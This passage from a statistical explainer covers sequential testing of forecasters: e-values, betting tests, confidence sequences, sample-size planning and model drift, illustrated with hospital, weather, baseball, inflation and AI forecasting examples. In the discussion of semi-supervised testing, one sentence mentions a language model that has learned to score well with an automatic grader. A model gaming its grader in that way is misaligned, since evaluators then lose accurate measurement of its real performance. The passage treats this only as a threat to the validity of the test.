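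The simplest remedy is to place no new bets after deciding to stop, and to wait for all open bets to settle. An agency that wants to announce a result immediately can assume that every open bet will lose. With bets at 0.8, the worst result reduces a series by a third, so Henzi and Ziegel's rule would require an average of 30 instead of 20. With the more cautious bets at 0.75, the required average would be 24.

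Arnold and colleagues give another threshold, which uses the highest value that each series has reached so far. The average of these values must be at least 20 × 2.718 × ln k, or about 75 for forecasts four weeks ahead. This is enough for a test, but the agency may want a true e-process, which it could combine with other evidence later. For that, Choe and Ramdas show how to shrink each series' highest value with a function called an adjuster before averaging. One common adjuster reduces a highest value of 1,000 to only about 21.

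Questions about several hospitals in the same week raise a similar difficulty, because all the bets are open together and one wave may decide them all. The agency can divide its stake equally among the hospitals, average their payoffs each week and multiply only the weekly averages. This is valid for any correlation between hospitals, but if they are independent, the stake grows more slowly than it could. If eight out of ten hospitals pass the number every week for ten weeks, the stake grows to only 1.6, compared with 13.1 from multiplying all 100 payoffs.

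### Comparison with p-values and Bayes factors

Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, but usually a larger one than a conventional test would give. The record of 80 events in 100 weeks, which passed the earlier test with a p-value of 0.016, has an e-value of 13.1. That is below the required 20 and corresponds to a p-value of 0.076. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, an ordinary t-test used once at a fixed time also generally had more power. Betting therefore offers little to an agency that can commit to a single test at a fixed date and trusts that test's assumptions. Other agencies can use betting, but they will often need a longer record.

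Converting a p-value into an e-value loses even more. A standard conversion turns a p-value of 0.016 into an e-value of about 3.4. Chugg and colleagues therefore recommend designing good bets for the problem from the start.

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, try to recover some power when outcomes are scarce. They test whether a new language model is more accurate than a baseline when human grading is expensive but automatic grading is cheap. After each batch, they fit a predictor to the human-graded answers, predict the grades of the other answers and bet on those predictions. Their guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but it requires the automatic grader to have the same error rates for the new model as for the baseline. A model that has learned to score well with the grader would violate this assumption.

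E-values are most useful when someone decides to collect more data. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1, which the researchers' manager finds promising enough to pay for 30 more patients. Combining the two p-values by the usual methods would be invalid, because those methods assume that the second group would have been studied whatever the first had shown. If other results from the first 50 patients would have led to a larger trial, the original p-value is invalid even if the manager cancels the extension.

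E-values allow the agency to extend a pilot because of its results. If the pilot gives an e-value of 4 and the next winter gives an e-value of 6, the combined e-value is 4 × 6 = 24. This assumes that the second e-value is valid given everything that happened in the pilot.

A small e-value is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true. An agency that never bets ends with a stake of 1 however good the model is, and one that bets too boldly can lose its stake even when the model is better. The agency has to run a second game with the roles reversed to look for evidence that the team is better. To keep the total false-positive rate at 5%, it should then require a stake of 40 in each game.

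A large e-value also does not confirm the probabilities behind the winning bet. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing a random number generator with a file-compression program. If the program shortens a supposedly random string by 10 bits, the e-value is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is strong evidence that the string is not random, but it does not show that the compression program describes how the generator works. Similarly, an agency that wins by betting at 0.75 has not shown that the true chance is 0.75.

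A Bayes factor is also a ratio of probabilities, but it averages over the possibilities within each hypothesis. Suppose the agency considers all chances from 0 to 0.7 equally likely if the model is no better, and all chances from 0.7 to 1 equally likely if it is. The average chance is then 0.35 under the null hypothesis and 0.85 under the alternative. A week when admissions exceed the number gives a Bayes factor of 0.85/0.35, or 2.43, in the model's favour, and a week when they don't gives 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected Bayes factor is about 1.77, so the Bayes factor is not an e-value, and a threshold of 20 would not guarantee a false-positive rate of 5%. The test by betting avoids this because its denominator uses the chance most favourable to the model under the null hypothesis.

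A Bayes factor, however, can be multiplied by the odds the agency gave beforehand that the model is better, to get the odds after seeing the data. An e-value generally can't be used this way, so a stake of 13.1 does not mean that the odds are 13 to 1 that the model is better. The two measures can coincide when the null hypothesis is a single probability distribution, because every Bayes factor against it is then an e-value.

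A common objection to e-values is that they depend on the analyst's choice of bets. A record of 80 events in 100 weeks gives an e-value of 13.1 with bets at 0.8, 6.5 with bets at 0.75 and 0.15 with bets at 0.9. Chugg and colleagues reply that p-values depend on the choice of test and Bayes factors on the choice of prior. But they concede that statisticians largely agree on power as the standard for a good p-value and disagree more about the standard for a good e-value. Henzi and Ziegel's simulations show why these standards are disputed. When the new forecaster's advantage was small, bets at the true chance, which maximise long-run growth, reached the threshold of 20 less often than their compromise bets did. The agency should write down its betting rule, including how it will learn from later outcomes, before the first outcome arrives. Otherwise someone could choose the bet that best fitted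 the record after seeing it, and neither Markov's nor Ville's inequality would apply.

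## Tracking average performance with e-processes and confidence sequences

Henzi and Ziegel's bets test the strong null. Choe and Ramdas instead test the weak null, that the model's average expected advantage has never been above zero. Their method also gives the agency a running estimate of that advantage.

### The forecasting game

Choe and Ramdas treat the record as a game played in rounds. In each round, both forecasters use whatever information they like to give a probability for an event before they see the outcome. The true chance of the event can depend on anything, including the forecasts, so even an adversary who had seen both forecasts could choose it.

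The agency wants to estimate Δₜ, the average of the expected score differences δ over the first t questions. This average can change with every question. The agency can't observe Δₜ, because Δₜ depends on the true chances, but the agency can calculate the average of the observed differences d.

Suppose the team forecasts 0.6, the model forecasts 0.8 and the true chance is 0.8, so δ is 0.04. If the event happens, d is 0.12, which is 0.08 above δ. If it doesn't, d is −0.28, which is 0.32 below δ. The expected value of d − δ is 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.

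The running total of these gaps is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's winnings at fair odds are an example. An epidemic may change δ from week to week, but d still equals δ on average, because δ is defined as the expected value of d. The observed average therefore differs from Δₜ only by chance. The agency needs a bound on this difference that holds at all times simultaneously.

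### An e-process for the average

The method needs a bound on the score differences. Let c be a number such that d always lies between −c/2 and c/2. Brier score differences lie between −1 and 1, so c = 2. The agency chooses a bet size λ between 0 and 1/c. Its e-process after t questions is

Eₜ = exp(λ × sum of d − ψ(λ) × Vₜ)

The first term rewards the model for its lead. The second is a penalty for variability, where

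Vₜ = (d₁ − γ₁)² + (d₂ − γ₂)² + … + (dₜ − γₜ)²

ψ(λ) = [−ln(1 − cλ) − cλ] / c²

Each γ is a guess at the next score difference, made before the outcome is known. Choe and Ramdas use the average of the earlier differences. They call the method "empirical Bernstein" because, like Bernstein's inequality, it uses the variance to bound how far a sum can deviate from its expected value, but it estimates that variance from the data.

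The proof rests on an inequality for any number x that is at least −c:

exp(λx − ψ(λ)x²) ≤ 1 + λx

Put x = d − γ and take expected values. The right-hand side becomes 1 + λ(δ − γ), which is at most exp(λ(δ − γ)). Dividing both sides by that exponential gives

expected value of exp(λ(d − δ) − ψ(λ)(d − γ)²) ≤ 1

The expression inside is therefore a valid betting ticket, whatever the true chance. Multiplying the tickets for all t questions gives a stake that nobody can expect to grow:

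Lₜ = exp(λ × (sum of d − sum of δ) − ψ(λ) × Vₜ)

The agency can't calculate Lₜ because it doesn't know the δs. But if the weak null is true, their sum is never above zero, so leaving it out gives a result, Eₜ, that never exceeds Lₜ. Since Lₜ is a valid stake, Ville's inequality applies to Eₜ too, and the chance that Eₜ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

### Why the bet size can't follow the results

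In Henzi and Ziegel's test, the agency may change its bet every week, but here it must keep the same λ throughout because the weak null bounds only the unweighted sum of the δs. If λ varied, the proof would need a bound on the sum of λ × δ, which can be positive even when the model has never been ahead on average.

Suppose the team and the model take turns being better by 0.04 each week, starting with the team. The model's average advantage is never above zero, so the weak null is true. An agency that noticed the pattern could bet with λ = 0.25 in the model's good weeks and nothing in the others. If the standard deviation in the good weeks is 0.10, its "e-value" would typically exceed 100 after 1,000 weeks, which would look like strong evidence against the weak null even though the null is true.

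The agency can still hedge by dividing its stake among several values of λ at the start and adding up the results. Choe and Ramdas average over the whole permitted range with a formula that can be calculated directly. In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that such averaging did not improve power much over a single fixed value. They suggest fixing λ at 1/(2c), which is 0.25 for Brier scores.

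### A worked example with 500 questions

Suppose the record contains 500 questions, with an average score difference of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The agency sets λ = 0.25.

- The sum of d is 500 × 0.03 = 15.
- Vₜ is about 500 × 0.15² = 11.25.
- ψ(0.25) is (0.693 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.0483.

The e-value is exp(0.25 × 15 − 0.0483 × 11.25) = exp(3.21), or about 25. This is above 20, so the agency can reject the weak null at the 5% level. Dividing the stake equally among λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would have given about 24.

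The variance estimate matters a great deal. Choe and Ramdas also describe a simpler version that uses only the bound on d, not how much the differences vary. On this record, its e-value would be at most 1.25 for any λ.

An ordinary t-test on the same data gives a t-statistic of 0.03/(0.15/√500), or about 4.5, and a one-sided p-value of about 0.000004. The e-value of 25 corresponds to a p-value of 0.04. Part of the difference arises because the e-value allows the agency to look at the results at any time. Because ψ(λ) is never less than λ²/2, the e-value can't be much above exp(t²/2), where t is the t-statistic. To reach 20, the agency therefore needs a t-statistic of about 2.45 or more, compared with 1.645 for a single test at a fixed date.

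But exp(t²/2) is about 22,000 in this example, so most of the loss has another cause. Even the best λ, chosen with hindsight, would have given only about 47. The test has to allow for a question on which the model loses a full Brier point, which keeps λ below 0.5. If the agency knew in advance that the two forecasts would never differ by more than 0.25, no score difference could exceed 0.5 in size. It could then use λ = 0.5, which would give an e-value of about 206.

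The same restriction makes this test weaker than Henzi and Ziegel's on short records. They scale each bet to the largest loss possible on that question, whereas a fixed λ has to be small enough for the riskiest question in the record. The earlier record of 80 events in 100 weeks gave an e-value of 13.1 against the strong null, but with λ = 0.25 it gives about 2.4 against the weak null.

This caution helps protect the agency when a record contains no rare events. In the earlier example of 100 weeks without an epidemic, the Diebold–Mariano statistic strongly favoured a model that always forecast zero over planners who correctly forecast about 1%. But the model's lead is only 0.0001 a week, so its e-value is about 1.003. A single epidemic would reduce its lead by about 0.02, twice what it had built up over the 100 weeks.

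### From e-values to a running interval

The argument that gives the e-process also gives an interval for the model's advantage. By Ville's inequality, there is a 95% chance that Lₜ always stays below 20. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into a lower limit for Δₜ:

Δₜ > average d − [ln 20 + ψ(λ)Vₜ] / (λt)

The limit is above zero exactly when Eₜ is above 20, so the test and the limit always agree. For a two-sided interval, the agency allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and raises the threshold from 20 to 40. The resulting intervals form a 95% confidence sequence, which means there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the value of Δₜ at that time, even if Δₜ keeps changing. Ordinary 95% intervals guarantee this only for one date chosen in advance.

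The table assumes that the average and standard deviation stay as they were in the example, with λ = 0.25.

| Questions | E-value | 95% confidence sequence | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | −0.122 to 0.182 | 0.001 to 0.059 |
| 500 | 25 | −0.004 to 0.064 | 0.017 to 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 610 | 0.011 to 0.049 | 0.021 to 0.039 |

At 500 questions, the e-value passes the one-sided threshold of 20 but not the two-sided threshold of 40, so the two-sided interval still includes zero. With a single λ, the interval also stops narrowing eventually, and in this example it would always extend at least about 0.004 on either side of the average. Averaging over many values of λ removes this limit, which is a good reason to do so if the agency wants a precise estimate.

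Choe and Ramdas compared their confidence sequence with standard tests in a simulation where two forecasters were equally good throughout, checking the results after every question. The chance that the Diebold–Mariano test had given a false positive passed 5% after roughly 100 questions. For Giacomini and White's test, it passed 5% after roughly 1,000. Both chances kept rising, while the confidence sequence's false positive rate stayed within its guaranteed limit.

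The e-process can fall as well as rise. In another simulation, one forecaster was ahead on average for part of the record and then fell behind. The e-value in its favour grew large and later dropped below 1. To see which forecaster is ahead now, the agency should use the current e-value or interval, not the highest e-value so far.

### Ten years of baseball

The baseball study shows that the method can detect a small advantage given enough data. Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with probabilities derived from the closing betting odds for all 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019. The 95% interval for FiveThirtyEight's average advantage in Brier score ran from about −0.0027 to −0.0006, so the betting odds scored better. The e-value against the claim that the odds had never been ahead on average was about 2,979.

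This is very strong evidence of a very small difference. A forecaster who always answered 50% was only about 0.009 worse than the odds, because baseball games are hard to predict. FiveThirtyEight was about 0.0016 worse, so it achieved roughly four fifths of the odds' improvement over always answering 50%. An e-value depends on the length of the record as well as on the advantage, so the agency should use the interval to judge whether an advantage matters.

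The confidence sequence also took around 10,000 games, about four seasons of the record, to begin to favour the odds.

### Rain forecasts and the two nulls

For the two methods of forecasting rain at Frankfurt, the e-value was above 100 against the strong null but only 1.28 against the weak null. The Diebold–Mariano p-value of 0.02 is equivalent to a t-statistic of about 2.05, so by the limit above, no choice of λ could have produced an e-value much higher than 8. The average advantage was therefore too small, relative to its variability, for this test to detect in 1,809 forecasts.

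The contrast is sharper for Brussels, where Henzi and Ziegel compared the full statistical method with its simpler variant and obtained an e-value of about 130, but Choe and Ramdas obtained only 1.08 against the weak null. An agency would have been wrong to read the first figure as evidence of a better average.

An e-value against the weak null is usually smaller than one against the strong null, because the weak null covers more possibilities. The order can reverse, though, because the two tests use different betting strategies. For the same pair of methods at Zurich, the e-value against the weak null was above 100, while the e-value against the strong null was 62.

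A conclusion can also lapse, as another comparison on the Brussels data shows. The 90% confidence sequence first showed one method ahead in 2012, no longer did from late 2012 to late 2015, and did again from 2016.

### Unbounded scores and delayed outcomes

The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so the method doesn't apply to it directly. One solution is to treat every probability below, say, 0.01 as 0.01. This bounds the score and keeps the guarantee, but the score is no longer proper.

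Another solution is to divide each d by K, the size of the difference under the outcome that favours the team. Henzi and Ziegel use the same ratio in their bets. The ratio is never below −1, which is enough to test whether the model is better and to calculate a lower bound on its average advantage on the new scale. A two-sided interval also needs an upper bound on the ratio, which exists only if the forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. For baseball, this approach confirmed that FiveThirtyEight was worse than the odds under the logarithmic score.

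However, rescaling changes the comparison, because it gives every forecast the same maximum influence. Suppose the team forecasts 0.6 and the model 0.8 on one question, where the true chance is 0.65. On another, the team forecasts 0.50 and the model 0.52, and the true chance is 0.6. The model's expected Brier advantages are −0.02 and +0.0036, so the team is better on average. Dividing by K changes these to −0.07 and +0.18, which makes the model appear better. Arnold and colleagues think equal influence will suit many applications but not all. It would not suit an agency that cares most about the weeks when its two forecasters strongly disagree.

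A third option is an asymptotic confidence sequence, which allows unbounded scores but requires their variability to stabilize in the long run. Its intervals are usually narrower on short records, but its guarantee is only approximate and is least reliable on those same records.

Delayed outcomes reduce power more here than they did for the strong null. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the agency again runs separate e-processes for odd and even weeks. It has to take the smaller of the two rather than their average, because the weak null allows the model to be better in odd weeks as long as it is worse in even ones. In one comparison at Frankfurt, the e-value was above 100 for forecasts one day ahead and only 1.5 for two days ahead. Averaging the two series gave 70, but that is evidence against the stricter claim that the method was not ahead in either series. Choe and Ramdas leave open how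 to construct a good confidence sequence for delayed outcomes.

### Several candidates at once

An agency may have several models to choose from. Arnold and colleagues extend the method to this case with a sequential model confidence set, a list of candidates that the agency updates after each outcome. With a stated probability, the list contains all the best candidates at every moment. "Best" can have three meanings:

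- The candidate is at least as good as every rival on every question.
- Its average has never been behind any rival's.
- Its average is not behind any rival's at present.

No candidate may satisfy the first or second definition, but at least one always satisfies the third.

Under the first two definitions, each candidate has an e-value that measures the evidence that some rival is better. This is the average of its e-values against the individual rivals. A correction for the number of candidates then replaces each candidate's e-value with the lowest average over any group of candidates that includes it. If three candidates have e-values of 30, 2 and 1, the lowest average for the first is (30 + 2 + 1)/3 = 11. The agency would drop that candidate from a 90% set, where the threshold is 10, but keep it in a 95% set, where the threshold is 20.

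The planning team can be one of the candidates. If it drops out, at least one model has been better than the team in the chosen sense, but the agency still has to find out which one.

The guarantee makes the sets large. In a simulation with 49 forecasters, one of them perfect, the 90% set contained the perfect forecaster throughout all 1,000 runs, but after 1,000 observations it had about eight candidates on average. An older method designed for a single test gave smaller sets, but when Arnold and colleagues applied it repeatedly, those sets contained the best forecaster only about 80% of the time instead of 90%.

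They also applied their method to six models that forecast weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States from June 2020 to March 2024. Two ensembles, which combined the forecasts of other models, stayed in the set throughout. One epidemiological model dropped out before a naive baseline that repeated the latest weekly count.

Under the third definition, a candidate that has dropped out can return. Arnold and colleagues tracked nine methods of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations. No method returned after dropping out when they averaged the scores over all stations, but at least one did at 110 of the individual stations. An agency that pooled scores from all its hospitals could similarly miss a model that had become competitive again at some of them.

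### Monitoring calibration in inflation forecasts

To check whether the model's probabilities can be trusted as stated, the agency can test their calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply. A comparison with the team doesn't show this. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) monitors the calibration of several models that forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. It uses e-values to test each model's forecasts against the outcomes, without comparing them with a rival's.

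One of these models forecast euro-area inflation a month ahead. Its e-value stayed near 1 for most of the period after 2010, rose sharply from late 2022 and eventually reached the order of 10 million. The model had become overconfident, and inflation fell outside the model's likely range too often. A conventional test of the whole record gave a p-value of 0.815, because the years of good calibration masked the failure.

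An e-value can fall while a model's forecasts are still miscalibrated. The same type of model initially gave forecasts for the United States that were too cautious, and the e-value rose to about 10,000 in the 1990s. In the early 2000s, its forecasts became too confident, yet the e-value fell. Grob and colleagues explain that the bets had been learned from the earlier error, so they lost when the error changed direction.

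The most accurate model can also be miscalibrated. The model with the smallest errors for American inflation one month ahead still showed clear evidence of miscalibration. A hospital model could beat the planners on average and still give a probability of 0.3 to events that happen half the time. An agency that calls in staff only when the probability is above 0.3 would then leave wards short-staffed in weeks when it should have called them in.

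## How many resolved forecasts are needed

Before collecting any forecasts, the agency can estimate how many resolved forecasts it will need. The number depends mainly on the size of the advantage it wants to detect and on how much the score difference varies from question to question.

### Planning a test at a fixed date

A one-sided test at the 5% level declares the model better when the average score difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the model's true advantage were exactly 1.645 standard errors, the average would pass that threshold only half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the usual target for power, the true advantage has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The standard error is the standard deviation (SD) of d divided by √n, so the required number of independent questions is

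n = (2.487 × SD / gap)²

where the gap is the model's expected advantage per question. In the running example, the gap is 0.04 and the SD is 0.16, which gives 99 questions. A gap of 0.01 with an SD of 0.10 takes 619.

The formula is a first estimate. The exact test in the running example had only 74% power on 100 questions, because it sets its threshold for a true chance of 0.7, where d varies more. Allowing for this raises the requirement from 99 questions to about 119.

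The gap is squared because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To detect an advantage half as large, the agency has to halve the error, which takes four times as many questions if the SD stays the same. The SD often falls too, since two forecasters with a small gap tend to give similar forecasts. If the model is exactly right and the team is off by g on every question, the gap is g² and the SD is at most g, so (2.487/g)² questions are always enough. That is 155 questions if the team is off by 0.2, 619 for 0.1 and about 2,500 for 0.05.

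Common rules of thumb differ because they assume different gaps. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* gives around 100 questions for telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, while FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives more than 1,000 for telling a good forecaster from a great one. With an SD of 0.10, 100 questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.025, and 1,000 to detect a gap of 0.008. For tests of language models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions when the SD is one third. He uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because he tests for a difference in either direction.

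In spring 2026, Metaculus found its professionals ahead of the bots by 1.25 points, and the width of the interval around that estimate implies an SD of about 18 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 1,300 questions, or more than four years at 99 questions a season and three seasons a year. Developers would replace the bots many times in that period. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points and the SD about 42, so 27 questions would have been enough.

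An observed gap is a poor basis for planning, however. The spring data are also consistent with a lead of 4.87 points, for which 86 questions would be enough. If the true lead were the 0.26 points that Wilson reports for the summer, the agency would need about 30,000 questions, even with the spring SD. The agency should instead plan for the smallest advantage that would change its decision.

### Planning a test by betting

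A betting test has no fixed length, but the agency can estimate how long it will usually run. The stake has to grow from 1 to 20, so its logarithm has to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing this by the expected growth per question gives

n = ln 20 / growth

With the best bet in the running example, the growth is 0.0257 per question and the test takes about 117 questions. If the true chance is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the best bet's growth falls to 0.00616 per question and the test takes about 486 questions. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) derives the rule behind these estimates, which approximates the average stopping time more closely as the threshold rises. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves lower limits on the average length of such tests and shows that well-designed e-processes can reach them.

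The table compares three tests, assuming that the questions are independent. The second test uses the best possible bet. The third, which concerns the average advantage, uses a fixed bet size of λ = 0.25.

| Team's forecast, model's forecast, true chance | Gap | SD | Fixed date, 80% power | Betting, strong null | Betting, weak null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 99 | 117 | 342 |
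| 0.6, 0.8, 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 464 | 486 | 844 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 619 | 597 | 1,486 |

The betting columns give average lengths, so they are not directly comparable with the fixed-date column. In the first row, the bet against the strong null has only about an even chance of reaching 20 within 99 questions, and it needs roughly 170 questions for an 80% chance. Zampieri (2026), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, found much the same in simulated clinical trials, each with enough patients to give a conventional test 80% power. A betting test that learned its bets from the data detected the treatment's effect in 47.5% to 49.5% of these trials, typically about halfway through enrolment.

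### Why some questions count for less

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call forecasting "an especially sample-hungry capability". Each question resolves only to yes or no, so a single outcome reveals little about whether a forecast of 70% was accurate. They compared AI forecasters on 1,499 questions and checked the rankings by repeatedly resampling their data. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a Brier score of 0.149, beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini, with 0.155, in 99.1% of the samples. These figures imply that the per-question difference between the two models' scores has an SD of about 0.10, so a new study would need roughly 1,650 questions to detect the same gap with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

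A second comparison used only 500 questions. Breaking each question into smaller ones improved the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.141 to 0.132. This gap was larger than in the first comparison, but breaking questions up gave the better score in only 94.4% of the samples, just short of the 95% needed to meet the one-sided 5% standard.

Questions on which the two forecasters agree add almost no evidence, because d is zero or close to it. Suppose the team and the model agree on four questions in five and differ on the fifth as they do in the running example. The average gap falls to 0.008, and the agency needs 520 questions. Only 104 of them involve a disagreement, which is close to the original 99.

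Related questions also count for less than their number. If the record consists of groups of k questions, and the score differences of any two questions in a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same standard error. In the earlier example of ten hospitals a week and a correlation of 0.3, it is the number of forecasts divided by 3.7. To match 99 independent questions, the agency needs about 366 forecasts, which takes 37 weeks. With a hundred hospitals it would still need 31 weeks, because a week cannot contribute more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent questions. If the weekly averages are also correlated from one week to the next, as in the earlier Diebold–Mariano example, the requirement for ten hospitals rises by a factor of 1.86, to 68 weeks.

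These corrections can be large. Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions in a reading test, which asks many questions about each passage, tripled the standard error, so about nine questions carried as much information as one independent question. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested AI systems that edit code, running each task 13 times. Depending on the system and the measure, the 13 runs carried as much information as between one and five independent tasks. The researchers had planned the size of the experiment without this correction, so their power calculation no longer applied.

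The study by Bosse and colleagues probably has a milder form of the problem. They removed duplicates, and a model that compared pairs of questions within each topic rated only 2% of the pairs as quite similar. But differently worded questions can still depend on the same events. The set includes 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza, all resolving within the same eleven weeks, and one ceasefire could settle many of them. Their resampling treats every question as independent, so it may overstate how stable the rankings are.

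### Ways to need fewer questions

If outcomes are expensive to establish, the agency can collect both sets of forecasts first and follow up only the questions on which they differ. In the example above, it would need about 100 outcomes instead of 520. It has to choose the questions using only the forecasts, and the result applies only to those questions. Either forecaster can have a large advantage on the omitted questions only if both are badly wrong in the same direction. If their forecasts differ by 0.02 and the true chance lies between them, the gap on that question is at most 0.0004. This selection saves little for hospital admissions, which the agency counts anyway.

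AI can also write and resolve the questions. Bosse and colleagues' system drafted 14,073 questions, kept 1,499 and later looked up the answers, which takes a person about 13 minutes per question. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found two wrong outcomes and two questions that the system should have annulled. Even a few wrong outcomes mean that many more questions are needed. If 2% of the outcomes in the running example are wrong at random, admissions appear to pass the number 78.8% of the time instead of 80%. The apparent gap falls to 0.035, and the number of questions needed rises from 99 to 134. If 5% are wrong, it rises to 224.

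Short-horizon questions supply the required number of outcomes sooner, though they don't reduce it. A weekly forecast from one hospital yields 50 outcomes a year, while a forecast of the whole winter yields one. The agency then has to assume that an advantage at one week carries over to longer horizons. Good Judgment objects that short-term questions limit what Metaculus's contests can establish. This is reasonable, since a model may react to this week's news faster than people do and still have no advantage when forecasting six months ahead. The objection doesn't apply if the decisions to be handed over are also weekly.

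Another way to need fewer forecasts is to reduce the variance of d. Giving both forecasters the same questions already removes much of it, because an unusual outcome worsens both scores. If the team and the model in the running example answered separate sets of questions, each would need 248 questions instead of 99. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can account for this effect by simulating how many questions are required when the same ones are hard for both models.

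Miller also recommends running a language model several times on each question and averaging its scores, since its answers vary from run to run. In his example with 198 questions, using ten runs instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The agency would gain much less because each winter happens only once. Repeating the forecast removes only the randomness in the model's answers, and in the running example all the variation in d comes from the outcomes. The agency also has to average the scores, not the forecasts. An average of ten forecasts usually scores better than a single forecast, so its score would be evidence about a different forecaster.

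When only some outcomes are reliable, the agency can combine them with less reliable ones. Suppose an audited count of admissions is slow, while an automatic count is immediate but gives the wrong outcome for 10% of questions. Prediction-powered inference calculates the average d from the automatic counts, then corrects it by the average error that those counts caused on the audited questions. With 1,000 automatic counts, the agency would need about 68 audited questions instead of 99, assuming it chose the audited questions at random from the same population.

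Tenzer and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference helps mainly when the easily obtained outcomes are plentiful and fairly accurate. Their own betting test can benefit from fewer and less accurate outcomes, but only if the error rates of those outcomes are stable. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need stable error rates because it estimates the errors anew from the audited sample.

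The agency can also use fewer questions by testing the weaker claim that the model is worse than the team by less than a chosen margin. This non-inferiority test adds the margin to the gap in the formula. With an SD of 0.10 and a margin of 0.02, the test needs 69 questions instead of 619 if the model is truly better by 0.01, and 155 if it is exactly as good as the team. Passing the test does not show that the model is better than the team.

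### Rare failures

None of these numbers is enough to rule out a rare disaster. Suppose the agency counts it as a failure when the model gives a surge in admissions a probability below 1% and the surge arrives. If failures occur independently at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

and since ln 0.05 is about −3, this rate is about 3/n. A record of 100 cases without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Ten hospitals with one forecast a week would need 58 years to supply that many. A single failure along the way raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the agency would then need about 47,000 cases.

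The 3 is approximately ln 20, which also appears in the betting formula. The agency can bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000 by risking its whole stake on each case. Each clean case multiplies the stake by 1/0.9999, and a failure reduces it to zero. The stake reaches 20 times its initial value after about 30,000 clean cases, so here the agency can check the results as often as it likes without needing a longer record.

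A better average score is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because the Brier score limits the loss on any question to 1. One failure in 1,000 cases adds at most 0.001 to the model's average loss, a fortieth of its advantage in the running example. Detecting a change of that size through the average would take about 160,000 questions. A model with this failure rate would have a 91% chance of completing the 99-question fixed-date test without a failure. Unlike the Brier score, the harm from a missed epidemic has no fixed limit, so the agency needs to count failures separately from the scores.

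An overseer needs fewer cases if it knows where failures would occur. Suppose the model can fail only in epidemic weeks, which make up 1% of all weeks. Then 300 epidemic weeks without a failure limit the failure rate in those weeks to 1%, and the overall rate to 1 in 10,000. But 300 real epidemic weeks would take as long to collect as 30,000 ordinary ones, so the overseer would have to simulate most of them. The bound would then depend on how closely the simulations resembled real epidemics, and it would not cover kinds of failure nobody had thought to simulate.

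## When the world or the model changes

The estimates of record length above assume that the model's advantage stays the same while the record grows. Ten hospitals that each supply one question a week take almost a year to reach 500, and the events, the model and the team can all change in that time.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose the team forecasts 0.6, the model forecasts 0.8 and the true chance is 0.75, which gives the model an advantage of 0.02. A change in any one of these three probabilities can remove or reverse the advantage.

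| What changes | Team's forecast | Model's forecast | True chance | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | +0.02 |
| Events: a new clinic takes some of the patients | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Model: a retrained version is overconfident | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.0175 |
| Team: the planners learn from their errors | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the last row, the model forecasts as well as ever, so an agency that tracked only the model's loss would not notice that the model's advantage had disappeared.

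Changes to the model can be abrupt. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, cite an AI agent that tests hypotheses with a target false-positive rate of 0.10. Replacing its language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised its estimated false-positive rate from 0.082 to 0.780 on one benchmark. A supplier may also change a model that the predictor relies on. In their wind-gust study, Arnold and colleagues suggest that some methods became competitive again partly because the weather model whose output all the methods corrected had changed.

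A change in the world may hurt one forecaster more than the other. Grob and colleagues found that simple benchmark forecasts of inflation generally stayed well calibrated, while one family of more complex models tended to be overconfident and failed worst during upheavals such as the global financial crisis.

Many other changes do no harm. The economist Barbara Rossi points out that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. She recommends evaluating the forecasts directly instead of testing for such breaks. For the agency, this means tracking the score difference d over time.

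### What each test still shows about the past

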